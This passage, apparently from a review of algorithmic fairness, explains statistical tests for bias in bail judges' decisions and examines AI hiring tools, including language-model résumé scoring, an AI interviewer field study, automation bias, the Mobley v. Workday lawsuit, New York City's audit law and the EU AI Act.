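His test assumes that a judge wants to avoid both needless detentions and failures to appear. Such a judge has a bar, and releases people whose risk is below it. The bar can be anywhere, and it can differ by race if the judge is prejudiced. The judge may also know things that are missing from the records. But among people who face the same bar, nobody released should be riskier than anybody detained, given what the judge knew. The average risk of any set of released people therefore can't be higher than the average risk of any set of detained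 people. The test checks this in five steps:

1. Choose the facts that may change the judge's bar, such as race and age. Assume that all other recorded facts, such as earlier missed court dates, matter only as clues to whether the defendant will return.
2. Train a model on people whom other judges released. Use it to sort the defendants in each race-and-age group into ten bands of predicted risk.
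3. In each band, calculate how often the people this judge released failed to appear.
4. In each band, use the results of lenient judges to calculate the highest possible failure rate among the people this judge detained.
5. Check whether released people in a high-risk band failed more often than detained people in a low-risk band could have done.

Suppose that in the lowest band, lenient judges detain 5% of defendants, and another 5% fail to appear after release. Even if everyone they detained would have failed, that makes at most 10% of the band. The judge under test detains 20% of similar defendants, and 4% of the band fail to appear after she releases them. The highest possible failure rate among those she detained is therefore

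(10% − 4%)/20% = 30%.

If the people she released from the highest band failed 40% of the time, she has ranked the two groups wrongly. She could release some of the first group, detain the same number from the second, and have fewer failures without changing how many people are in jail.

Rambachan ran the test on the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. Testing 25 people separately will make one or two look mistaken by chance, so the last column corrects for this:

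| Facts that may change a judge's bar | Judges flagged, uncorrected | Judges flagged, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The last row is higher even though allowing more facts should make judges easier to excuse. This is probably because the risk bands are drawn separately within each group and so change from row to row.

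His summary that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes therefore refers to 5 of the 25 busiest judges among the 265 in his data. The figure is a minimum for those 25, because the test can miss mistakes. When one defendant fails to appear and another returns, the model ranks the first as riskier only about 69% of the time. Poorly sorted risk bands make judges' wrong rankings harder to detect, but they don't make correct rankings look wrong.

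The largest errors all involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest bands, and most involved Black defendants. Where the estimates were precise enough to tell, the flagged judges acted as if the safest and riskiest defendants differed less in risk than they do.

### What the test takes for granted

Rambachan shows that the test could never prove a mistake if every recorded fact could change a judge's bar, or if nothing were known about the people in jail. Its results depend on which facts are allowed to change the bar, a choice made in the first step. For example, a judge who knowingly releases riskier women because many of them care for children would look mistaken unless sex were one of those facts.

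The test doesn't separate bias from noise either. A judge who tossed a coin would fail it by releasing many people from the riskiest band and detaining many from the safest. The test can also miss racial prejudice. If the risk threshold for release is allowed to vary by race, a judge who knowingly holds Black defendants to a lower threshold can pass. But race doesn't explain the mistakes that the test did find, because the corrected share of flagged judges is 24% whether or not the threshold can vary by race.

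Rambachan also simulated replacing the flagged judges with an algorithm. He scored the results by a weighted sum of failures to appear and needless detentions, and compared the worst scores that the missing outcomes allow. Replacing the judges only for the safest and riskiest defendants was never worse than keeping them for everyone, and for some weights it was up to 20% better. Replacing them completely could be up to 25% worse. It did no better, or did worse, when a needless detention counted for 0.3 to 0.8 times as much as a failure to appear. For some weights, judges who passed the test could also do better than the algorithm. An algorithm that beats these judges on average may therefore do better in the extreme cases but worse in the middle.

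In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges made overrides that were no better than random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked. A court that looked only at the average override would conclude that judges should never override the algorithm, and would lose the benefit of those who do it well.

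### Comparing defendants who would behave the same way

Black defendants in New York are less likely than white defendants to be released. Part of that gap could reflect differences in risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, therefore compare white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. Misconduct here means failing to appear or being arrested for a new crime. In an invented example, a judge hears 100 cases from each group:

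| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| Would behave | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| Would commit misconduct | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Everyone | 80 of 100 (80%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

The overall gap is 12 percentage points. Among people who would behave it is 7.5 points, and among the others it is 10. Three-quarters of the 200 defendants would behave, so the average gap between people with the same behaviour is

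0.75 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 10 = 8.1 points.

About two-thirds of the overall gap is therefore discrimination by this measure. The rest comes from the higher average risk of the Black defendants.

Nobody can fill in this table directly, because we don't know what detained people would have done if released. But only one number is missing for each group, which is how many would commit misconduct if everyone were released. If we knew that this number was 20 for the 100 white defendants, and saw 10 commit misconduct after release, the other 10 would be among the detained. Arnold and colleagues estimate the missing number from lenient judges. Suppose judges who release 80% of white defendants see misconduct from 12.5% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 16.25%. A straight line through these points reaches 20% for an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

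The true relationship might not be a straight line. Rambachan warns that if no judge releases nearly everyone, such estimates can depend on the shape the researcher assumes for it, so he uses upper limits instead.

Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 of the 6.8 points in New York's release gap, or 62%, to discrimination by their most conservative estimate. They estimate that 87% of judges discriminated against Black defendants. Stricter judges and those who heard a smaller share of cases with Black defendants discriminated more, and newly appointed judges discriminated less. Comparing only people with similar charges and criminal records would have lowered the estimate from 4.2 points to 3.5, because it would have missed some of the discrimination that works through charges and records.

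Police practice can also affect the estimate. If officers rearrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, Black defendants' recorded risk rises and more of the release gap looks justified.

The figures of 87% and 20% are compatible because they measure different things. A judge who predicts risk perfectly but applies a stricter standard to Black defendants makes no prediction mistakes and still discriminates. The measure used by Arnold and colleagues also includes *statistical discrimination*, in which a judge treats a person according to the average for their group. They found signs of both statistical discrimination and racial bias. Their simulations suggest that the estimates are good enough to act on. In these simulations, release quotas for the most discriminatory judges would reduce average discrimination by 36%, and quotas for all judges would nearly eliminate it.

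### Average cases and marginal cases

The *outcome test* looks for prejudice in the results of decisions. One version compares how often searches of two groups find contraband. A bail judge who is prejudiced against Black defendants will release them only if they are especially safe. The riskiest defendants she releases, called the *marginal* cases, should then commit less misconduct if they are Black than if they are white.

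Researchers who compare everyone a judge released, instead of the marginal cases, can reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose a judge releases white defendants with a risk of up to 40%, but Black defendants only up to 30%:

| Risk of failing to appear | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60, all released | 20, all released |
| 25% | none | 60, all released |
| 35% | 20, all released | 20, all detained |
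| 60% | 20, all detained | none |

She releases 80 people from each group. About 10 of the white defendants (12.5%) and 16 of the Black defendants (20%) fail to appear. She releases every white defendant with a 35% risk of failing to appear and detains every Black defendant with the same risk, even though the averages suggest that she is too lenient with Black defendants.

Comparing the first judge with a second who has similar cases can show how risky her marginal defendants are. If the second judge releases only people with a 5% risk of failing to appear, he releases 60 white defendants, 3 of whom fail to appear, and 20 Black defendants, 1 of whom does. The first judge releases 20 more white defendants and has 7 more failures, a rate of 35%. She releases 60 more Black defendants and has 15 more failures, a rate of 25%. The lower rate among the additional Black defendants correctly indicates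 that she holds Black defendants to a stricter standard. Cowgill used the same division to find the pass rate of the candidates whom only the machine would interview.

This calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. If they disagree about who is dangerous, the difference between their results may reflect not only the marginal cases but also defendants whom only the strict judge would release.

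Arnold and colleagues point out that a correct outcome test can detect racial preferences and false stereotypes, but not statistical discrimination based on accurate averages, and that it doesn't measure the total amount of discrimination. It also can't tell a preference from a stereotype. Suppose another judge uses a bar of 40% for everyone but wrongly believes that each Black defendant is 10 points riskier than they are. She would make exactly the same decisions as the prejudiced judge in the table.

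### Giving several people the same case

Where cases aren't randomly assigned, an organisation can create its own comparison by giving the same case to several people. Suppose three panels of five graders score an application that deserves 70 points. Each panel scores it once with a name from group A and once with a name from group B, mixed in with enough other applications that nobody notices the repetition:

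| Panel | Scores with group A name | Scores with group B name | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 62, 66, 69, 73, 80 | 0 |
| One prejudiced grader | 69, 70, 70, 70, 71 | 20, 69, 70, 70, 71 | 10 |
| Shared prejudice | 69, 70, 70, 70, 71 | 59, 60, 60, 60, 61 | 10 |

In a noise audit that used only the group A version, the first panel would fail and the other two would pass. Using only the group B version would also expose the prejudiced grader in the second panel. But the third panel's graders would look reliable in both versions, because they all take off the same 10 points and so agree closely. An auditor could find that penalty only by changing the name, and would have to suspect that names matter to try it.

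Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022), in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, varied the format of each case as well as who graded it. They used 100 recorded job interviews from Aspiring Minds, a company that sells automated interview scoring. In two experiments, one with participants in the United States and one in India, they randomly assigned graders to read a transcript, hear the audio or watch the video. If graders who watched the video gave one group lower scores than graders who read the same answers, the cause would have to be something in the applicants' appearance or manner. The lower scores could reflect prejudice or differences in a relevant skill, such as speaking clearly.

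The researchers also gave the graders questionnaires about topics such as nationalism, attitudes to women's rights and reliance on their feelings. They found that graders can differ systematically, and that a hiring model can correct for some of these differences if the company measures them before training. The correction cannot remove a bias that all the graders share. If nationalist graders take 16 points off foreign applicants' scores and all the others take off 10, adjusting the nationalists' scores to match the others' still leaves foreign applicants 10 points too low. Two of the five researchers work for Aspiring Minds, and the company could review the paper before publication.

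Even without repeated cases, an employer can compare graders' average scores for each group, as long as it assigns applications at random. This identifies unusual graders, like the second panel's, with almost no extra work. But it doesn't show whether the unusual grader or the majority is wrong, because the only fair grader at a prejudiced firm would also look unusual.

### The same criminal history with four descriptions

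Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, used repeated cases to study people with and without AI advice. They took criminal histories from the COMPAS data and assigned each one to a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman. They drew names and ages at random from real defendants in each group. Race and sex therefore no longer predicted reoffending, so a participant who used them was not relying on a real pattern in the cases.

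The 48 participants, recruited online and without special expertise, decided whether to grant parole under three conditions:

- alone
- with a recommendation from an AI system
- with a recommendation and a chart of the system's possible ethnic bias.

With the chart, their decisions were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they worked alone. The improvement over recommendations without the chart was marginal, so the advice itself may account for much of the benefit.

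But the researchers had designed that advice to be balanced, and had randomly generated the bias figures in the charts. The experiment shows that people can become fairer with even-handed advice, but not what they would do with a system that had learned prejudice from past parole decisions. The participants also weren't parole officers, so their unaided decisions are a poor guide to the human benchmark in a real parole system.

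Ben-Michael and colleagues' randomised trial of machine advice is better for measuring the benchmark, because it involves real cases and the people who normally decide them. The experiment by Daish and colleagues is better for detecting prejudice, because it uses matched sets of four defendants, which real cases don't provide.

### When experts agree

Weighting can't make up for missing outcomes when experts reject every case of a certain kind. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose adding such cases to the training data, labeled with the outcome that the experts' consistent decisions imply.

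Suppose a child-welfare hotline receives 1,000 similar reports and staff dismiss 980 of them. They investigate the other 20 because of something the caller said that isn't in the data, and find serious harm in 10. A model trained only on the investigated reports would estimate a 50% risk for every such report. If it also counts the dismissed reports as harmless, the estimate falls to 1%, which is much more accurate if the staff were right to dismiss them.

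The staff may all have been wrong in the same way. Suppose the reports concern wealthy families, whom staff are reluctant to investigate, and the true risk is 20%. Adding the dismissed cases then trains the model to reproduce that reluctance. For these cases, the label now mixes decision and outcome, which is what made Rambachan and Roth's third model inherit prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues recognise this danger, and also suggest using the added cases to check whether a model trained on selective labels might be unreliable or discriminatory.

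As at the bank, the hotline could find out whether the staff were right by investigating a random sample of dismissed reports. In a sample of 50, it would expect to find no cases of harm if they were right and about 10 if they weren't. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the same point about diagnoses, where finding biased labels may take a specially designed experiment.

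### How strong would hidden information have to be?

When nobody can run such an experiment, researchers can use *sensitivity analysis* to ask how much the missing cases would have to differ from the observed ones to overturn a result. In one version of his test, Rambachan does not use the lenient judges. He instead assumes that the rate at which detained people would fail to appear if released is at most a fixed multiple of the rate for released people with similar records.

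Suppose 5% of the people a judge released from the safest band failed to appear, and 40% of those she released from the riskiest band did. If the people she detained from the safest band were up to four times as risky as those she released from it, at most 20% of them would have failed to appear. She would then have made a mistake by detaining them while releasing riskier people. The same conclusion holds for any multiple below eight. A defender of the judge would have to argue that what she saw in court could identify people at least eight times as risky as others with the same file.

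The analysis can't establish whether she saw anything of the kind. It narrows the disagreement to the size of one number, which people who know the courtroom may be able to judge. Rambachan got similar results from this version and from the one based on lenient judges. The method doesn't protect against false records, because it assumes the recorded outcomes are correct.

### Rerunning a method with errors aimed at one group

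The tests so far examine the people, but a developer can also test how a learning method would respond if those people were prejudiced. Memarrast and colleagues added only random errors to their data. A harder test would concentrate the same number of errors in one group's records.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 510 reoffended in group A and 390 in group B. The developer falsifies 200 of the 2,000 outcomes in two different ways:

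| Records | Group A, reoffended | Group B, reoffended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51% | 39% | 12 points |
| 100 outcomes in each group flipped at random | 50.8% | 41.2% | 9.6 points |
| 200 false reoffences added in group A | 71% | 39% | 32 points |

The developer then trains the method on each version, including the original, and scores all the results against the original outcomes. If a method does well with the random errors but badly with the targeted ones, its reported tolerance of noise is weak evidence of how it would handle prejudice. Iofinova and colleagues included deliberate corruption of this sort in their tests of FLEA. No one seems to have published such a test of superhuman fairness.

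Rerunning the method with simulated errors measures how vulnerable it is to them, but can't show whether the actual demonstrators were prejudiced. The original outcomes may also contain the errors that the developer is trying to imitate. The developer could try several plausible patterns by aiming errors at a small subgroup, at qualified people only, or at cases near the cut-off.

### Telling prejudice from bad faith

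None of these statistical tests can show motive, because a judge who is unaware of their bias and one who is hostile can produce the same results. In US law, as Arnold and colleagues explain, a disparate impact claim concerns the effects of a practice, while a disparate treatment claim generally needs other evidence of intent to discriminate.

Giving judges accurate risk figures may sometimes show whether they treat Black defendants more harshly because of a false belief or a stricter standard. In the earlier example, one judge applied a stricter standard to Black defendants and another overestimated their risk by 10 points. If a court gave both judges accurate figures for each kind of defendant, the second should start releasing Black defendants with a 35% risk, while the first would have no reason to change. The court would get better evidence by continuing to monitor decisions after the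 judges think the exercise is over, since a hostile judge might behave well while being watched. An honest judge might also fail to change because he or she distrusts the figures.

Checking the recorded facts is more direct. A lender could take 50 refusals from each group and compare the recorded incomes with the original payslips. Careless officers would make mistakes in both directions and in both groups. If the recorded incomes were too low in 15 of the group B files, too high in none, and correct in nearly all the group A files, carelessness would be a poor explanation. The lender would then have grounds to read the officers' messages and interview them. It should also stop using their files as training data until someone has checked the other entries.

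## Hiring software in 2025 and 2026: comparisons with recruiters and claims in court

Surveys suggest that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Some of the newer tools use language models, which learn mostly from internet text and from people's feedback on their answers, not from one employer's files. This makes it harder to identify the people whose examples a model learned from, and the model may have biases that didn't come from any recruiter.

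### Language models that score résumés

An, Huang and two colleagues tested five language models on about 361,000 fictitious résumés, as they describe in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They assigned experience, education and skills at random and chose names that suggest a particular race and sex. The models, which scored each résumé from 0 to 100, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3-70b and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because qualifications were random, any systematic difference between groups had to come from the names. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's average scores compared with those of white men:

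| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| Men | 0 | −0.30 |

All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. The differences are small, but they can change the outcome for applicants near a cut-off. Suppose an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants. A Black woman's chance of advancing is then 1.7 percentage points higher than a white man's, a white woman's is 1.4 points higher, and a Black man's is 1.4 points lower.

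An auditor who looked only at race could miss most of this. With equal numbers of men and women, Black applicants average 0.04 and white applicants 0.11, a gap of 0.07 points. The penalty for Black men is about four times as large, but Black women's higher scores partly offset it in the average.

A model that simply copied employers would probably not produce this pattern. In a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. A model that had learned this preference should score Black women below white women, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women higher. An and colleagues suggest that internet text may over-represent certain views, and that developers trying to remove some biases may have overcorrected them and introduced others. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right. Developers have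 since replaced all five models, so the exact figures may not apply to current software.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much larger differences with three models of another kind, which rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. When the researchers compared white and Black men, about 83% of the top tenth of résumés belonged to white men. The white share was 70–77% against Asian men and 61–77% against Hispanic men, depending on whether the jobs were high-paid or low-paid.

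Both studies found that Black men did worse than white men, but the sizes of the effects aren't comparable, because a ranking can turn a tiny difference into a large one. If résumés were otherwise identical, a penalty of 0.3 points would put every Black man below every white man. Wilson and colleagues' résumés also stated race for everyone except white candidates, for example by listing a "Black Student Union" instead of a "Student Union". Part of the gap could come from the extra word, which has nothing to do with the job description.

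### An AI interviewer with human judges

Unlike these two tests, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) compared a model with recruiters, at the interview stage. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). After an initial screening, they randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports that 67,056 applicants were randomised, including 53,660 in the direct comparison between AI and human interviewers.

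Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire, so the AI's role was limited to interviewing. Professional recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would produce worse results, but they led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days.

The increase in offers is weak evidence, because it could mean only that recruiters liked the AI's interviews. Retention is a better test. Since all these percentages refer to everyone who applied, we can divide the retention ratio by the job-start ratio, and 1.17/1.18 is about 0.99. People who started work after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for 30 days as those who started after a human one. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* also reports that the productivity of those hired did not decline.

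Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains mainly to reduced noise. Human interviewers vary in what they ask, while the AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more information relevant to hiring. Unlike Goldberg's models, which replaced the psychologists' judgments, the AI only conducted the interviews. The same kind of recruiters still judged the applicants, so any bias they shared could remain.

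The headline results cover offers, job starts, retention and productivity, but don't compare offer rates by race or sex. Applicants reported significantly less gender discrimination in AI interviews, according to the recruitment vendor FactoryFix. Their reports cover only how the interviewer treated them, because applicants can't see how a recruiter later compared them with other people. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI's interviews, and that recruiters needed about twice as long to review its notes.

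In another field experiment, *Better Together* (2025), some recruiters saw a report from an AI interview as well as each candidate's résumé. They chose people with weaker résumé scores but stronger skills, as assessed by the AI. This shows that the reports influenced the recruiters, but not that the recruiters chose better candidates, because the AI that advised them also assessed the candidates' skills.

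### When people follow a biased recommendation

Employers often keep a person in the process as a safeguard. Only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024, according to a survey that Wilson and colleagues cite. Two studies covered in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* found that applicants reacted better to an employer if a manager reviewed the AI's rejection.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether such a reviewer would correct a biased system. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for an interview. Two white candidates and two from one other group were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable, so participants who avoided the fifth had to favour one group. Participants first chose without advice, then with recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers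 based the moderate bias on the three ranking models they had tested.

The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 rounds. For high-paid jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | System favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
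| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Other candidates only | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference without advice, but when the system gave biased advice, their choices nearly matched its recommendations, whichever group it favoured. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor partly followed them. When the system recommended only non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, these people were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than without advice.

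But the experiment made it easy to follow the system. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could let the recommendation decide between them, and the system never recommended the unsuitable candidate. Recruiters might resist more often if the software recommended someone obviously worse. The participants also came from an online panel, and many had little hiring experience. The researchers had to discard 429 rounds because the system had recommended the groups in the wrong proportions. Even so, real recruiters can be just as suggestible. In Cowgill's hiring experiment, they agreed with the machine much more often when they could see its assessment.

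Human review can't make up for a biased system if the reviewers mostly do what it recommends. But following a system can also help. Participants in Daish and colleagues' study seemed to become fairer when given even-handed advice, and most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm.

Recruiters' decisions also stop being an independent benchmark once the system's advice influences them. Suppose recruiters without advice choose someone from group A in 50 of 100 close contests. A faulty system recommends group A in 75, and the recruiters now choose group A in 75. An auditor who compares the system with these decisions will find no difference. Comparing it with the recruiters' earlier decisions would show that it favors group A in 25 more contests.

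If the company trains its next system on the new decisions, that system will learn to choose candidates from group A three times as often as candidates from group B. Fixing the original fault won't help, because the recruiters' decisions already reflect it. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that a similar loop could amplify bias in policing. Officers who watch one neighbourhood more closely record more crime there, and predictions based on those records can send more police there.

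An employer could preserve the benchmark by hiding the system's recommendation from recruiters in a random sample of cases. In 100 close contests, chance would usually move the share of the recruiters' picks that came from group A by about 5 points, so a difference of 25 points would be easy to see. The employer would have to keep these cases separate from the rest and use recruiters who had not learned the system's preferences from other cases.

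### Mobley v. Workday

An employer might defend its software by showing that it discriminates no more than recruiters did. The best-known US lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, shows why this defense may not be enough. Workday sells software that employers use to screen and rank applicants. Derek Mobley says that employers using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). He sued in 2023, and others have since joined him.

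According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the plaintiffs claim that Workday's tools inherit bias, either by relying on biased training data or by mimicking earlier discriminatory hiring. Workday replies that its tools consider only job qualifications and that employers make the hiring decisions.

The court hasn't decided whether the software discriminates. Its rulings so far concern which claims can go ahead:

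- It accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" if employers had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to it (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)).
- In May 2025, it provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over sue together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that this required them to meet only a "low bar".
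- In June 2026, it allowed claims under California law, and a claim that the software uses signs of disability such as gaps in employment. It dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to deny the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. The hearing is scheduled for March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

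### Is "no worse than people" a defence?

Some of the claims against Workday are for disparate impact. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article from the University of Miami Law Review, describes three steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a specific, apparently neutral practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
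3. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer equally well without such an effect, if the employer refused to adopt it.

The first step compares groups of applicants under the same practice, regardless of how recruiters used to treat them. Suppose recruiters selected 30% of group A and 15% of group B, and new software selects 30% and 21%. The software narrows the gap, but applicants in group B could still sue over what remains.

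The human benchmark could matter at the third step. If recruiters had treated the groups more equally and chosen equally good staff, the plaintiff could propose going back to them. But an employer whose software beats its recruiters hasn't ruled out a better alternative. For example, the same software might work just as well without the feature that causes the gap.

Workday also compares its software with human decisions, noting that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This may help Workday argue that its software did not cause an individual's rejection. But it is weak evidence about discrimination, because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful whether or not the employer uses the software. The results would also look the same if the software had copied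 recruiters' prejudices perfectly.

A better test would compare selection rates by age, but according to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained don't include it. The Commission for Racial Equality foresaw this problem at St George's when it asked for the application form to include a question about racial origin.

Under Connecticut law, using automated hiring technology has been no defence to a discrimination claim since October 2026. According to Mills, the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing but doesn't have to. Federal agencies have moved in the opposite direction since an executive order of April 2025 directed them to give disparate impact a lower priority.

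### New York City's selection rates

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers since July 2023 to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year. The audits report an *impact ratio* for each group, as Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, explains:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group.

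Under the US *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.80 suggests that a practice disadvantages a group. The comparison is again with other applicants, so software can do better than recruiters and fall short, or do worse and pass:

| Who selects | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer's recruiters | 30% | 15% | 0.50 |
| First employer's software | 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
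| Second employer's recruiters | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |
| Second employer's software | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |

The impact ratio can be calculated without knowing who deserved selection, but it can't separate discrimination from differences in qualifications. It can also miss a real bias. In An and colleagues' experiment, if 35% of white men reached the cut-off, GPT-3.5 Turbo would advance about 33.6% of Black men and 36.7% of Black women. The ratio of Black men's rate to Black women's, the highest of the three, is 0.92. That is well above 0.80, even though the names alone caused the difference.

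Barach proposes checking individual decisions by replacing details that reveal a person's group with those of the advantaged group, then scoring the application again. Collier's test at St George's worked in much the same way. On the Adult data, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score would find 55% of the people harmed. This result is partly circular, because Barach uses the same rescoring to decide who was harmed. The method also misses any stand-in for race or sex that the auditor hasn't listed.

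In December 2025, state auditors called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", citing misdirected complaints and superficial reviews of employers' published audits. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### The EU's data rules and the missing right answer

The EU's AI Act classes software that screens job candidates as high-risk. Its rules for such systems were postponed and will apply from December 2027. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, especially if a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as happens when recruiters follow biased advice and their decisions are fed back into the system.

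These rules require data that suits the system's purpose and matches the facts, but no comparison between the system and recruiters. Article 10 also doesn't define "error". If a prejudiced recruiter rejected a good applicant, the label "rejected" accurately records a bad decision. A developer who wants to predict recruiters' decisions could call the label correct, while one who wants to find good employees should treat it as an error.

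The Act also requires human oversight, which many people want. In a US study, *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), 777 participants preferred human decisions to automated ones in three of four scenarios. Under Article 14, developers must enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this should mean effective measures, not just a warning. Wilson and colleagues' results support this view, since participants who distrusted the recommendations still followed them.

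Enforcing the duty will be hard because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing the true, unbiased outcome. They discuss a developer that promises its system will select each group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the developer's promise. But the employer may still think the selection fair, and selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law doesn't require the developer's 80% threshold, and it has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics.

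This problem is most serious for a single decision. Over many decisions, researchers can sometimes detect bias without knowing the right answer in each case. An and colleagues did this by assigning qualifications at random, and Wilson and colleagues did so by matching candidates for quality. An employer could run similar tests on its own software and recruiters, but the tests wouldn't show whether the qualifications the employer rewards make someone good at the job.
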